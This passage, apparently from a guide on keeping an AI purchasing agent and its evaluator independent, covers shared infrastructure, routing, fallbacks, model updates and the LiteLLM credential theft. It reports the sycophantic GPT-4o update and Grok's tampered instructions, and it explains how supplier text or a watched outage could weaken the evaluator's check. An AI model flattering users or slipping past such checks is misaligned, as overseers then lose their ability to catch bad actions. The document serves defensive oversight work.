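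Memphis is a more serious candidate, at least for Claude and Grok. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, and Anthropic was by far its best-known partner. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out that SpaceXAI did not name the partners or disclose what had gone wrong. Anthropic spoke of infrastructure without mentioning an outside supplier, and declined to comment to WIRED. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran somewhere else, so a fault confined to Colossus 1 would not explain Grok's failure. A common fault would have to be at Colossus II, or in power or network equipment that served both sites.

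The timing supports a link between Claude and Grok more than the mere overlap does. Suppose that two providers each have 25 outages a year, that each outage lasts three hours, and that they start at random. Two outages overlap if they start within three hours of each other in either order, a window of six hours, so the expected number of overlaps in a year is

25 × 25 × 6 / 8,760 ≈ 0.43

That is about one every two years, with no common cause. Outages starting within seven minutes of each other would be much rarer, about one every sixty years. The rates are invented, and real outages cluster in working hours, when traffic is high and engineers make changes, which makes coincidences likelier. The seven-minute gap is also uncertain. OpenAI's status page put the start of its outage at 7:58, according to IBTimes Australia, a quarter of an hour after the time its spokesperson gave. CircleID called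 Grok's failure the earliest, although the times it gave put Claude's first. Cloudflare's status page shows that unlikely coincidences do occur, and people write about the mornings when they do.

Settling the question would require knowing which data centres handled the Claude requests that failed. If most were in Memphis, and requests to Anthropic's other sites succeeded, the shared site would be the obvious explanation. If requests failed equally at Amazon's and Google's sites, the fault was probably Anthropic's own. A fix that moved traffic away from Memphis would also suggest a problem at the shared site, while one that reversed a change Anthropic had made would suggest the company's own error. Anthropic had caused an earlier outage, in December 2025, by misconfiguring its own network routing, as it acknowledged in *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

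The evidence that OpenAI shares a site is weak. SpaceX is not among the six cloud infrastructure suppliers that OpenAI lists for its API, though a list of direct suppliers might not include a site that one of them rents from SpaceX.

Another possibility is that Claude and Grok users moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ITPro found people suggesting this on X, and the timing allows it, since ChatGPT failed 80 minutes after Claude. The routing error OpenAI mentioned doesn't rule this out, because a surge can expose a fault in the software that distributes requests. OpenAI's traffic records would show whether requests rose steeply after 6:23 and whether errors increased with the load. Its change log would show whether somebody altered the routing just before 7:43. If the errors began abruptly right after such a change, while traffic was normal, displaced users would be an unlikely cause.

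None of the three companies had published a detailed root-cause report by the next day, and none appears to have done so since. A fault in Memphis may have affected Claude, but no public evidence links it to OpenAI's outage, and all three failures could have been separate.

A buyer using Grok for the agent and Claude for the evaluator lost both for more than two and a half hours. What the buyer should do next depends on the cause. Moving the evaluator away from Memphis would help if the site caused the outages, but not if they coincided by chance. If users switched en masse from one provider to another, the most popular alternative would be a poor fallback, because other users would switch to it too.

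### One deletion, two copies

An administrator can remove a service even when every machine is working. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, ran much of its business on Google Cloud. In May 2024, its members could not log in to their accounts, and full service took more than a week to return.

The chief executives of UniSuper and Google Cloud explained the failure in a joint statement. UniSuper had kept duplicates in two geographic areas to protect against outages and loss. A mistake in setting up its private cloud, a group of servers that Google reserves for one customer, led to the deletion of UniSuper's subscription and, with it, the duplicates in both areas. UniSuper recovered partly because it also had backups with a different provider.

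Google later said that its staff had left one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool. The system filled in a fixed term of one year, then automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because Google sent one only when a customer had requested the deletion. By this account, both copies were in two zones of a single region, closer together than the joint statement implies. Google also said that backups in its ordinary storage service in the same region survived.

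The backups survived the deletion because they belonged to a different service from the lost servers, even though they were stored nearby. If two copies are held under one subscription, storing them in separate locations protects them from a fire or a power cut, but not from a mistaken deletion.

### Rights over accounts, traffic and logs

The same applies to an agent and its evaluator. Several parties may hold rights over both products, including some that have no part in building or running either.

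| Who holds the rights | What they could do to A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 |
|---|---|
| The buyer's own administrator | Remove a login that both need, change which records each may read, delete logs stored in the buyer's account |
| A gateway operator that both use | Read or alter requests and replies, revoke keys, change where requests go |
| A model provider that both use | Suspend A's and B's accounts, lower their limits, remove access to a model |
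| A cloud company that both use | Suspend subscriptions, refuse logins, delete stored data |

The buyer's administrator is the easiest to overlook, because the buyer trusts that person and doesn't think of its own IT department as a provider. Companies commonly route staff and software through one login system. If A's agent and B's evaluator both use it, one mistaken change to a group's permissions can stop both. A less visible failure could occur if an administrator tidying up access rights removed the evaluator's permission to read the supplier register. B-Check 2 might then keep returning verdicts based only on the quotation, without the independent evidence that made it useful.

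Reading traffic requires fewer access rights than many buyers assume. Encryption protects a request between one machine and the next, but a gateway usually has to decrypt the request to decide where to send it. A content-delivery network that inspects requests for attacks must also decrypt them, and the operator's servers need the plain text for the model to process. Contracts may forbid these companies to store or use what passes through, and hardware protections can limit who sees it. Still, an intruder at a shared gateway could read both the agent's proposals and the evaluator's objections, and could learn from the objections which orders get through.

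An account's administrator can often turn off logging, shorten the retention period for records, or delete them. If the records of the agent's actions and the evaluator's verdicts are in the same cloud account, anyone who steals one administrator password can change the agent's permissions, disable the check and erase the evidence of both. A mistake can do nearly as much damage. If an administrator sets retention to seven days to save money and a supplier then disputes a two-week-old order, A and B may both be unable to show what their products did.

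## Routing: how one model name can lead to different systems

B could label B-Check 2 with the right model name without knowing which company's server will answer the next request. Software chooses the server separately for each request, often in several steps. A gateway selects a host, the host selects a machine, and either may substitute another model when the first one fails or declines the request. A-Buyer 3 and B-Check 2 can therefore share an operator for some orders but not others.

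### How a gateway chooses a host

OpenRouter is a gateway to models from many companies. Several hosts may offer the same model, especially if its weights are public, and a customer who sends only the model's name leaves the choice of host to OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* says that the gateway by default prioritizes hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of these, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, and keeps the rest as fallbacks.

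Suppose three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 for the same amount of text. Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they receive about 73%, 18% and 8% of requests. If the $2 host has an outage, it goes to the back of the queue and the other two receive 90% and 10%. If instead the $3 host cuts its price to $1, its share rises from 8% to 44%. Either way, B's customers get a different mix of operators, although neither they nor B has changed anything.

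Elsewhere, OpenRouter's documentation describes the rule differently. Hosts close to the best share most of the traffic, weaker ones keep a small share so that the gateway can detect improvement, and a host with far more errors than the others gets no traffic until it recovers. The two descriptions may date from different times. B could not work out its own mix of hosts from prices alone.

OpenRouter customers can override the default routing. They can ask for the lowest price, the highest speed or the shortest delay, restrict requests to named hosts, or forbid fallbacks. They can also leave the choice of model open. One setting uses whichever of several listed models is fastest at that moment. Another has a service called NotDiamond pick a model for each prompt, so two requests sent a minute apart could go to different models under the same product name.

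The response shows little of this beyond the name of the model that answered. OpenRouter's *Router Metadata* explains that customers see the host, the failed attempts and any changes to the request only if they ask for them with each request. In OpenRouter's sample record, the gateway has shortened a conversation from 42 messages to 30, which could remove the very clause an evaluator was supposed to check. OpenRouter calls the record experimental and omits it from cached answers, so B could use it to investigate a bad verdict, but it would make a poor permanent audit trail.

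### The same open weights at different hosts

The same weights can behave differently on different hosts. One reason is that a host can save memory and computation by storing the model's numbers at lower precision, with fewer digits than the maker used. OpenRouter's precision filter has settings from 4 to 32 bits per number, and one for hosts whose precision is unknown, but the filter is off unless a customer turns it on. OpenRouter warns that lower precision can make answers worse for certain prompts, so B could test fifty ordinary orders, find no difference, and still get a worse verdict on the next one.

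Hosts also differ in how much text they can handle and which settings they support. If a request states a maximum answer length, OpenRouter skips hosts that can't produce an answer that long. For many other settings, OpenRouter can by default still send the request to a host that doesn't support the setting, and the host will ignore that setting. If B fixes the seed for the model's random choices to make verdicts repeatable, they might repeat at one host but not at another.

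Tool calls are a third source of differences. A model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format, and the serving software uses a file called the chat template to arrange the conversation and tool descriptions the way the model learned in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's near-perfect tool-calling results for Kimi K2 on vLLM, a program for serving models. It advises using a copy of the model recent enough to include Moonshot's updated chat template. Two hosts with identical weights could therefore differ in how reliably their tool calls work because one had downloaded the older template.

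Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares tool calling across hosts. On 15 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard endpoint, 1,984 on its Turbo endpoint and 1,703 at Fireworks, the company through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5. The calls at all three were correctly formatted, but the model called tools 13% less often at Fireworks than on Moonshot's standard endpoint.

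If B-Check 2 used tool calls to consult the supplier register, a 13% drop in calls would leave it without that evidence for some orders. But the test allowed randomness in the answers, so some of the gap may be chance, although Moonshot's own two endpoints differed by only 26 calls. The totals don't show which host made better decisions. Moonshot competes with the hosts it tests, and Fireworks may have changed its setup since the test.

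When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, it explained in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong decoding settings, which control how the software picks each next word. Further tests showed widespread differences between outside hosts and Moonshot's own API. Moonshot's test set now includes mathematics problems with very long answers, because short tests can miss lost precision and faults in the memory a model uses while generating text.

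All of this can happen without a host deceiving anyone. A reseller that passes off a cheaper model as a better one is a separate problem, which calls for external tests.

### How a provider chooses a machine

When a request reaches a provider, software called a load balancer decides which machine handles it. OpenAI explains part of its method in its guide to prompt caching, which lets a machine reuse earlier work on the opening of a prompt. The saved work stays on one machine, so OpenAI tries to send requests that begin alike to the same machine. Within one customer's organisation and region, the choice depends on how busy the machines are, a fingerprint of the prompt's opening, and a label the customer can supply. Above 15 requests a minute, some may go to other machines.

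OpenAI reports how many tokens (short pieces of text) came from the cache. If the number is high, B can conclude that the request reached a machine that already held the same opening. B can't tell from the number which machine it was or whether A's agent used it too.

B-Check 2 probably begins every request with the same instructions, so its requests would tend to go to the same few machines. A fault on one of those machines could distort many verdicts in a row while barely changing the provider's average performance.

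### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and published the results in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company found three separate faults in the systems that served the models, and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. At the time, Anthropic was running Claude on processors from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and offering it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

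The first fault was in routing. Anthropic had set up servers for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. From 5 August, some short requests went to those servers and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic didn't explain why the servers did badly with short requests.

On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong kind of server. Customers couldn't tell from the model's name which kind of server had handled their request, since both ran Sonnet 4.

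Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that after a server answered a request, follow-ups were likely to go to the same server. Some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Sticky routing also makes repetition a weaker safeguard. Suppose B-Check 2 judged each order twice in one conversation and required two approvals. If each request had an independent 16% chance of reaching a wrong server, both would reach one 2.6% of the time. If the second request always went to the same server as the first, both would reach a wrong server 16% of the time.

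The routing fault affected the three routes very unequally:

| Route to Sonnet 4 | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 5 August |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | From 12 August |
| Google's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | 27 August to 16 September |

Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but did not finish rolling it out to its own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, and to Bedrock until 18 September.

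The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration mistake on the Google processors (TPUs) behind Anthropic's own API. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

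The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates software into instructions for a particular processor. A model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks at random from the likelier ones. On TPUs, many chips share this work and must identify the same token as the most probable. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit arithmetic to run faster. The steps then sometimes gave different results, and the software dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround.

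In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this part of the software to fix the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding another fault. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (how much work the processors do at once). The same prompt could succeed and then fail on the next try, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

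Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5, suspected it in Opus 3, and couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. It reversed the change for all three models and switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's pre-release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial with a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Noise in the evaluations could also easily hide misrouting that affected 0.8% of requests. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live systems, where they could catch routing errors.

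User complaints didn't quickly reveal the causes either. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine load-balancing change.

The second and third faults didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. If A had used Claude through Anthropic's API and B had used it through Bedrock, B's evaluator would have avoided most of the trouble even though both products used the same model. This is good evidence that a separate route can protect against serving faults, although the figures are Anthropic's own. The protection was incomplete because the routing fault appeared on all three routes. AWS runs the servers for Bedrock, so its systems and Anthropic's presumably shared some routing software.

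### When a filter declines the request

A provider may also change the model on purpose. Anthropic's newer models have safety classifiers, which scan requests for dangerous content and can decline them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response, so a monitor that only counts errors will miss it. Customers can have the API retry the request on another Claude model, either one that Anthropic recommends or one of up to three that they name, but this is off by default. In Anthropic's own apps and Claude Code, automatic switching is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with a notice and a label on the answer, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

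On the API, only a classifier's refusal triggers the retry. If the first model is overloaded or fails, the customer gets the error. After a switch, the API can send the rest of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Every response includes the name of the model that answered, and a marker shows where the model changed. Later answers sent directly from the fallback model don't have the marker, so B would need to check the model name in every response.

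The classifiers for Opus 5 check all of the model's input, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch to another model. A supplier might therefore be able to influence which model evaluates its quotation. For example, a paragraph about hacking tools in the small print could be enough to switch the order to the older Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. The request logs named the model that answered, but at first only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs an extra check and may offer a retry on a faster, weaker model, which the user can decline. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how API users get an error or temporarily lose access instead of being given a substitute model. An error is inconvenient, but it lets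 B know that there was no verdict.

The same switch can affect tests of a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has testing software that can send Opus 4.8 any request Fable 5 declines. When it does, the score measures the two models together.

OpenRouter's fallback between models is much broader. Once customers set it up, any error can trigger it by default, including an outage, a rate limit, a moderation flag or a prompt that is too long, according to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*. OpenRouter also accepts a list of models under `fallbacks`, the setting name Anthropic uses. If B moved its program from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter and kept that list, a rule written for refusals would also apply to outages.

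### A fallback to the agent's own provider

Suppose A-Buyer 3 runs on provider X, while the evaluator, B-Check 2, runs on provider Y and falls back to X. On an ordinary day, 5% of the evaluator's requests go to X because they are too long for Y's model, exceed a limit or trigger a filter. When Y is down, all of them go to X.

If Y is down for 20 hours a year and orders arrive at a steady rate, the share of checks that X handles over the year is

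(8,740 × 5% + 20 × 100%) / 8,760 ≈ 5.2%

B could truthfully tell the buyer that almost 95% of checks ran on a separate provider. During those 20 hours, none did.

The effect on errors depends on how many mistakes the agent and evaluator share when both use X. Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of the agent's bad orders when running on Y and 40% when running on X.

| Period | Checks handled by X | Bad orders missed |
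|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 5% | 11.5% |
| Y is down | 100% | 40% |
| Whole year | 5.2% | 11.6% |

Someone planning a fraud can read a public status page and wait for Y to fail, which makes the outage more dangerous than it would be if bad orders arrived at random. In that case, those 20 hours would account for less than 1% of the year's missed orders. If Y's other customers also move to X and overload it, the buyer loses both the agent and the evaluator. If A has also set up its agent to fall back to Y, an outage at either provider leaves both products running on the other.

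The 5% on ordinary days may also be more harmful than it looks, because those requests aren't a random sample. If one order in twenty comes with a contract too long for Y's model, those contracts always go to the agent's own provider. The buyer probably most wants an independent check on long and unusual orders.

B can turn the fallback off, but orders will then wait until Y recovers or somebody checks them by hand. If B keeps the fallback, it should record which provider judged each order so that the buyer can find and recheck the orders from those 20 hours.

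## Updates: how one change reaches the agent and its evaluator

If someone updates a component behind B-Check 2, the evaluator might begin approving orders it used to reject, even if its name and route stay the same and B sends every request to one operator with no fallback. If A-Buyer 3 depends on the same component, the update changes the agent too.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists many things that can change behind an endpoint, often without notice to customers. A provider may train the model further, store its numbers at lower precision, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Changing the processors or compiler can also alter the model's answers. The table adds filters, settings and gateways. It describes common practice, and a contract may promise more.

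| What changes | Who can change it | Do customers hear about it? | Does a pinned version prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model maker, or a company that trains the model further | Usually for a new model, less reliably for a small update | Yes, until the version retires |
| System prompt | The seller of the product, or the operator | Seldom, unless the company publishes its prompts | No |
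| Safety filters | The model maker or the operator | Sometimes | No |
| Default settings | The operator or the gateway | Sometimes, in a changelog | Not for settings the customer leaves open |
| Serving software | The operator | Seldom | No |
| Compilers and processors | The operator and its suppliers | Seldom | No |
| Gateway packages | The package's maintainers, once a customer installs the new release | In release notes | No, but the customer can pin the package as well |

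A pinned version is a model name that is meant to always refer to the same model, but it fixes little besides the weights. Anthropic's August 2025 faults arose in the systems that served Claude, so pinning the model would not have avoided them.

### Aliases, pinned versions and retirement dates

An alias, unlike a pinned version, is a model name whose target can change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that sends requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* described Gemini aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable version when Google releases it. If A and B both used such an alias, the agent and the evaluator would get a new model at the same time without either company changing its code.

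A pinned name often includes a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The date doesn't protect it from retirement, and OpenAI plans to shut down that version and plain `gpt-5` together on 11 December 2026. Model makers promise different amounts of notice:

| Provider | Minimum notice | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | The model stops accepting ordinary API requests |
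| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |

The entries for Anthropic come from its *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud also typically returns an error when a program requests a retired model, according to its *Model versions*.

OpenAI may shorten its timeline when safety or compliance requires it. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of six. Its list does not include a reason.

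When a provider retires models, two separate products can also end up on the same replacement. OpenAI recommends `gpt-6-luna` as the replacement for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and `gpt-6.1-sol` for both GPT-5 and o3. If A had built its agent on GPT-4o and B its evaluator on GPT-4.1, following this advice would leave both with the same weights. OpenAI tells customers to compare the old and new models before switching, but A and B would each test only their own product. Fine-tuning doesn't postpone the switch, since OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the base model.

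A reseller can set its own dates for withdrawing models. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove four Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. That was about a month's notice, half of what Anthropic promises its own customers. Individual subscribers on annual plans kept Claude Sonnet 4.6, so access to a model can depend on the customer's plan as well as on the reseller.

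One company can also follow separate update schedules for the same model name in its app and its API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 3 April 2026 as the date GPT-4o left ChatGPT completely, nine months before the API shutdown. GPT-5.5 left ChatGPT in October 2026 but was not on OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns in November. If B's staff had checked orders by hand in ChatGPT while A's agent called the same model through the API, the staff would have had to change models, but the agent would not have.

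### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also change a model without renaming it. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong with the last one.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal, a score used in training to decide which answers to strengthen, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting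 sycophancy.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluations and the users' feedback, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for about four or five days.

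OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A buyer who relied on announcements would have had no reason to retest that Friday. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to let concerns about behaviour block a release.

Sycophancy is a bad fault in an evaluator, because its job is to disagree. If A and B had both built on the updated model, the agent might have become more likely to accept a supplier's terms, and the evaluator more likely to accept the agent's reasons. Fewer people would have noticed the fault than in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could recognise flattery. Hardly anyone reads a purchasing evaluator's verdicts, and those who do could easily take an extra approval as good news.

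### Three changes to Grok's instructions

OpenAI could reduce the GPT-4o fault overnight because changing a system prompt takes much less work than replacing a model. Such easy changes can also cause problems, as when xAI's Grok assistant ran on X with altered instructions three times in 2025. The table is based on xAI's explanations.

| Date | What changed | Who changed it | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
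|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | A new line told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee who had not asked for approval | Users found the line in Grok's public instructions | xAI reversed it once users pointed it out |
| 14 May | An unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa | Somebody who bypassed xAI's review | Users saw the replies | The replies appeared to stop by the next day |
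| 7 July | An update to surrounding code added outdated instructions, and Grok posted antisemitic replies | xAI, by mistake | xAI saw the replies the next morning | 16 hours |

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, gave the February explanation, which Nolan (2025) quotes in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said the system was working as it should because users had been able to read the prompt and object. That is a fair point about openness, but it is less reassuring about control, because one employee had changed a public product's answers without anyone else's consent.

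Somebody made the May prompt change at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and xAI took nearly two days to explain it, according to Newsday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had a review process for prompt changes by then, but somebody circumvented it. The company promised stricter checks, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

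Less than two months later, the July fault reached Grok by a different route. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the assistant had added the old instructions. Someone reading the prompt that xAI meant to use would probably not have found them. xAI tested the instructions and identified a few lines as the cause, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

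According to the full statement reproduced in *Groks instructies*, the language model had not changed and no other service built on Grok models was affected. Pinning the model would therefore not have helped users on X. An evaluator that called Grok through the API would not have had the fault, even though it shared the assistant's name and weights.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the 4 July weekend xAI had also edited the public instructions, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The two edits came within days of each other, and nobody outside xAI can easily separate their effects. The same difficulty would face a buyer if A changed its agent's prompt in the week that a provider updated the model underneath.

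### A malicious release of a gateway package

In all these cases a company harmed its own product by accident or through an employee, but an outsider can also take over an update channel. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, which JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes as a free software package that lets a program call more than 100 model APIs in a single format. Many developers use LiteLLM as their gateway or as part of one.

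LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that on 24 March attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, a public repository of Python packages. The code searched the machine it ran on for passwords and keys, then sent them to a web address that did not belong to LiteLLM. The stolen data could include logins for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, database passwords, and anything stored in environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs.

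Such code is especially dangerous in a gateway, which needs a key for every provider it calls. Programs often keep these keys in environment variables on one machine, and an installed package can usually read whatever the program using it can read. Suppose a buyer runs A's agent on provider X and B's evaluator on provider Y, and sends both through one copy of LiteLLM. The models, servers and accounts are separate, but one bad release would expose the keys to both providers. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it, which could also interrupt the agent and the evaluator at the same time.

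Separate gateways would not have been enough if A and B had each installed the latest LiteLLM that day. Either company might also have been using LiteLLM without knowing, because some agent frameworks install it automatically.

LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities, and always fetched the newest version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they believe attackers compromised Trivy and got in through it. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lasting passwords for publishing new releases, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then appear to have uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI, without touching LiteLLM's source code. Trivy had more access than it needed to check LiteLLM for vulnerabilities.

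FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine that blocked further downloads came 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. The *Incident Report* counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions.

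PyPI's figure is easier to believe. PyPI estimates that people and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or only about 68,000 times in 40 minutes. At that rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 2 hours 32 minutes, and 119,000 is 46% of that. This fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

The rest were safe because they had specified a particular version. LiteLLM's official image, a packaged copy of the gateway and its dependencies, was also safe because it used fixed versions. PyPI recommends also keeping a lock file, which records a checksum for each package, a short code calculated from its contents. If somebody replaces a package's file under the same version number, the checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects the file. Customers of a hosted model can't make this check because they never receive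 the weights, so they have to trust that a pinned model name still refers to the same weights.

### An update that leaves the alarm rate unchanged

People noticed the GPT-4o and Grok faults because the answers looked wrong. When one update changes both the agent and the evaluator, the figures a buyer watches may stay the same.

Suppose an agent, A-Buyer 3, handles 1,000 purchases and gets 50 wrong. Its evaluator, B-Check 2, flags 40 of the 50 and raises no false alarms. Both products use the same model, and an update then makes that model treat a missing delivery date as unimportant. The agent now also places 50 orders with no delivery date. The evaluator still flags the same 40 errors, but none of the new ones.

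| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent's errors | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the evaluator flags | 40 | 40 |
| Errors the evaluator misses | 10 | 60 |
| Alarm rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 40% |

The buyer's dashboard shows a 4% alarm rate in both periods, even though six times as many bad orders get through in the second. Checking the alarms doesn't reveal the increase, because all 40 in each period are genuine and the evaluator appears as accurate as before.

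The buyer can detect the change by testing both products on a fixed set of cases with known answers. It stores 1,000 past purchases, and people work out the right decision for each from contracts and records, without using either product. The agent then handles all 1,000, the evaluator checks the results, and the buyer compares both with the known answers. If the set resembles ordinary work, the test would find about 10 missed errors before the update and 60 after it. Even 200 cases would show a rise from about 2 to 12. Because the cases are the same each time, the rise can't be due to harder orders that month.

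In this example, testing the evaluator only on a file of the agent's old mistakes would not reveal the problem. The file would contain no missing delivery dates, because the agent didn't use to make that mistake, and the evaluator would still catch 80% of the mistakes in the file. The buyer also has to run the agent again or add kinds of error that the agent has not yet made.

The buyer could also have someone check a random sample of approved orders. The evaluator approves 960 orders in each period, and the share of bad ones among them rises from 1% to about 6%. Checking a sample takes more effort than using the fixed set, because someone has to work out the right answer for each new order, but it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to put in the fixed set.

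The test cases should go through the same endpoint, gateway and account as real orders, or they could miss a fault in any of these. The buyer should run them on a schedule as well as after announcements, because the GPT-4o update came without an announcement. Storing the cases and past results away from the provider also makes sense. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would shut down its Evals service, which customers used for such tests, on 30 November.

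### The case for fast, common updates

Updates also carry repairs, so A and B should not freeze everything or rule out ever updating at the same time. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was itself a fast change to everyone's model, and it worked because customers did not have to do anything. If each customer had needed to install the repair, some would have kept the sycophantic model for months.

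Security fixes strengthen the case for keeping the evaluator up to date. When a maintainer fixes a hole in a gateway, the published fix can also help attackers find the hole in copies that nobody has updated. An evaluator kept on an old version so that it differs from the agent might be easier to break into than the agent. Small companies gain the most from automatic updates because they rarely have staff to read security notices.

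As a compromise, PyPI suggests waiting a few days before installing any new package release. A three-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, because PyPI blocked them within hours. Waiting works only if somebody else examines the release in the meantime, since otherwise any malicious code would still be there when the wait ended. PyPI works with security researchers who scan new packages, and it also received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users.

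Three days is also a long time to leave a vulnerability unpatched when attackers already know about it. PyPI therefore advises users to watch for known vulnerabilities and exempt security fixes from the wait, as two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, do by default. B could do the same with the evaluator, installing urgent fixes at once and running the fixed cases right afterwards. For any other update, it would run the cases before accepting it.

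## How to trace who stands behind both paths

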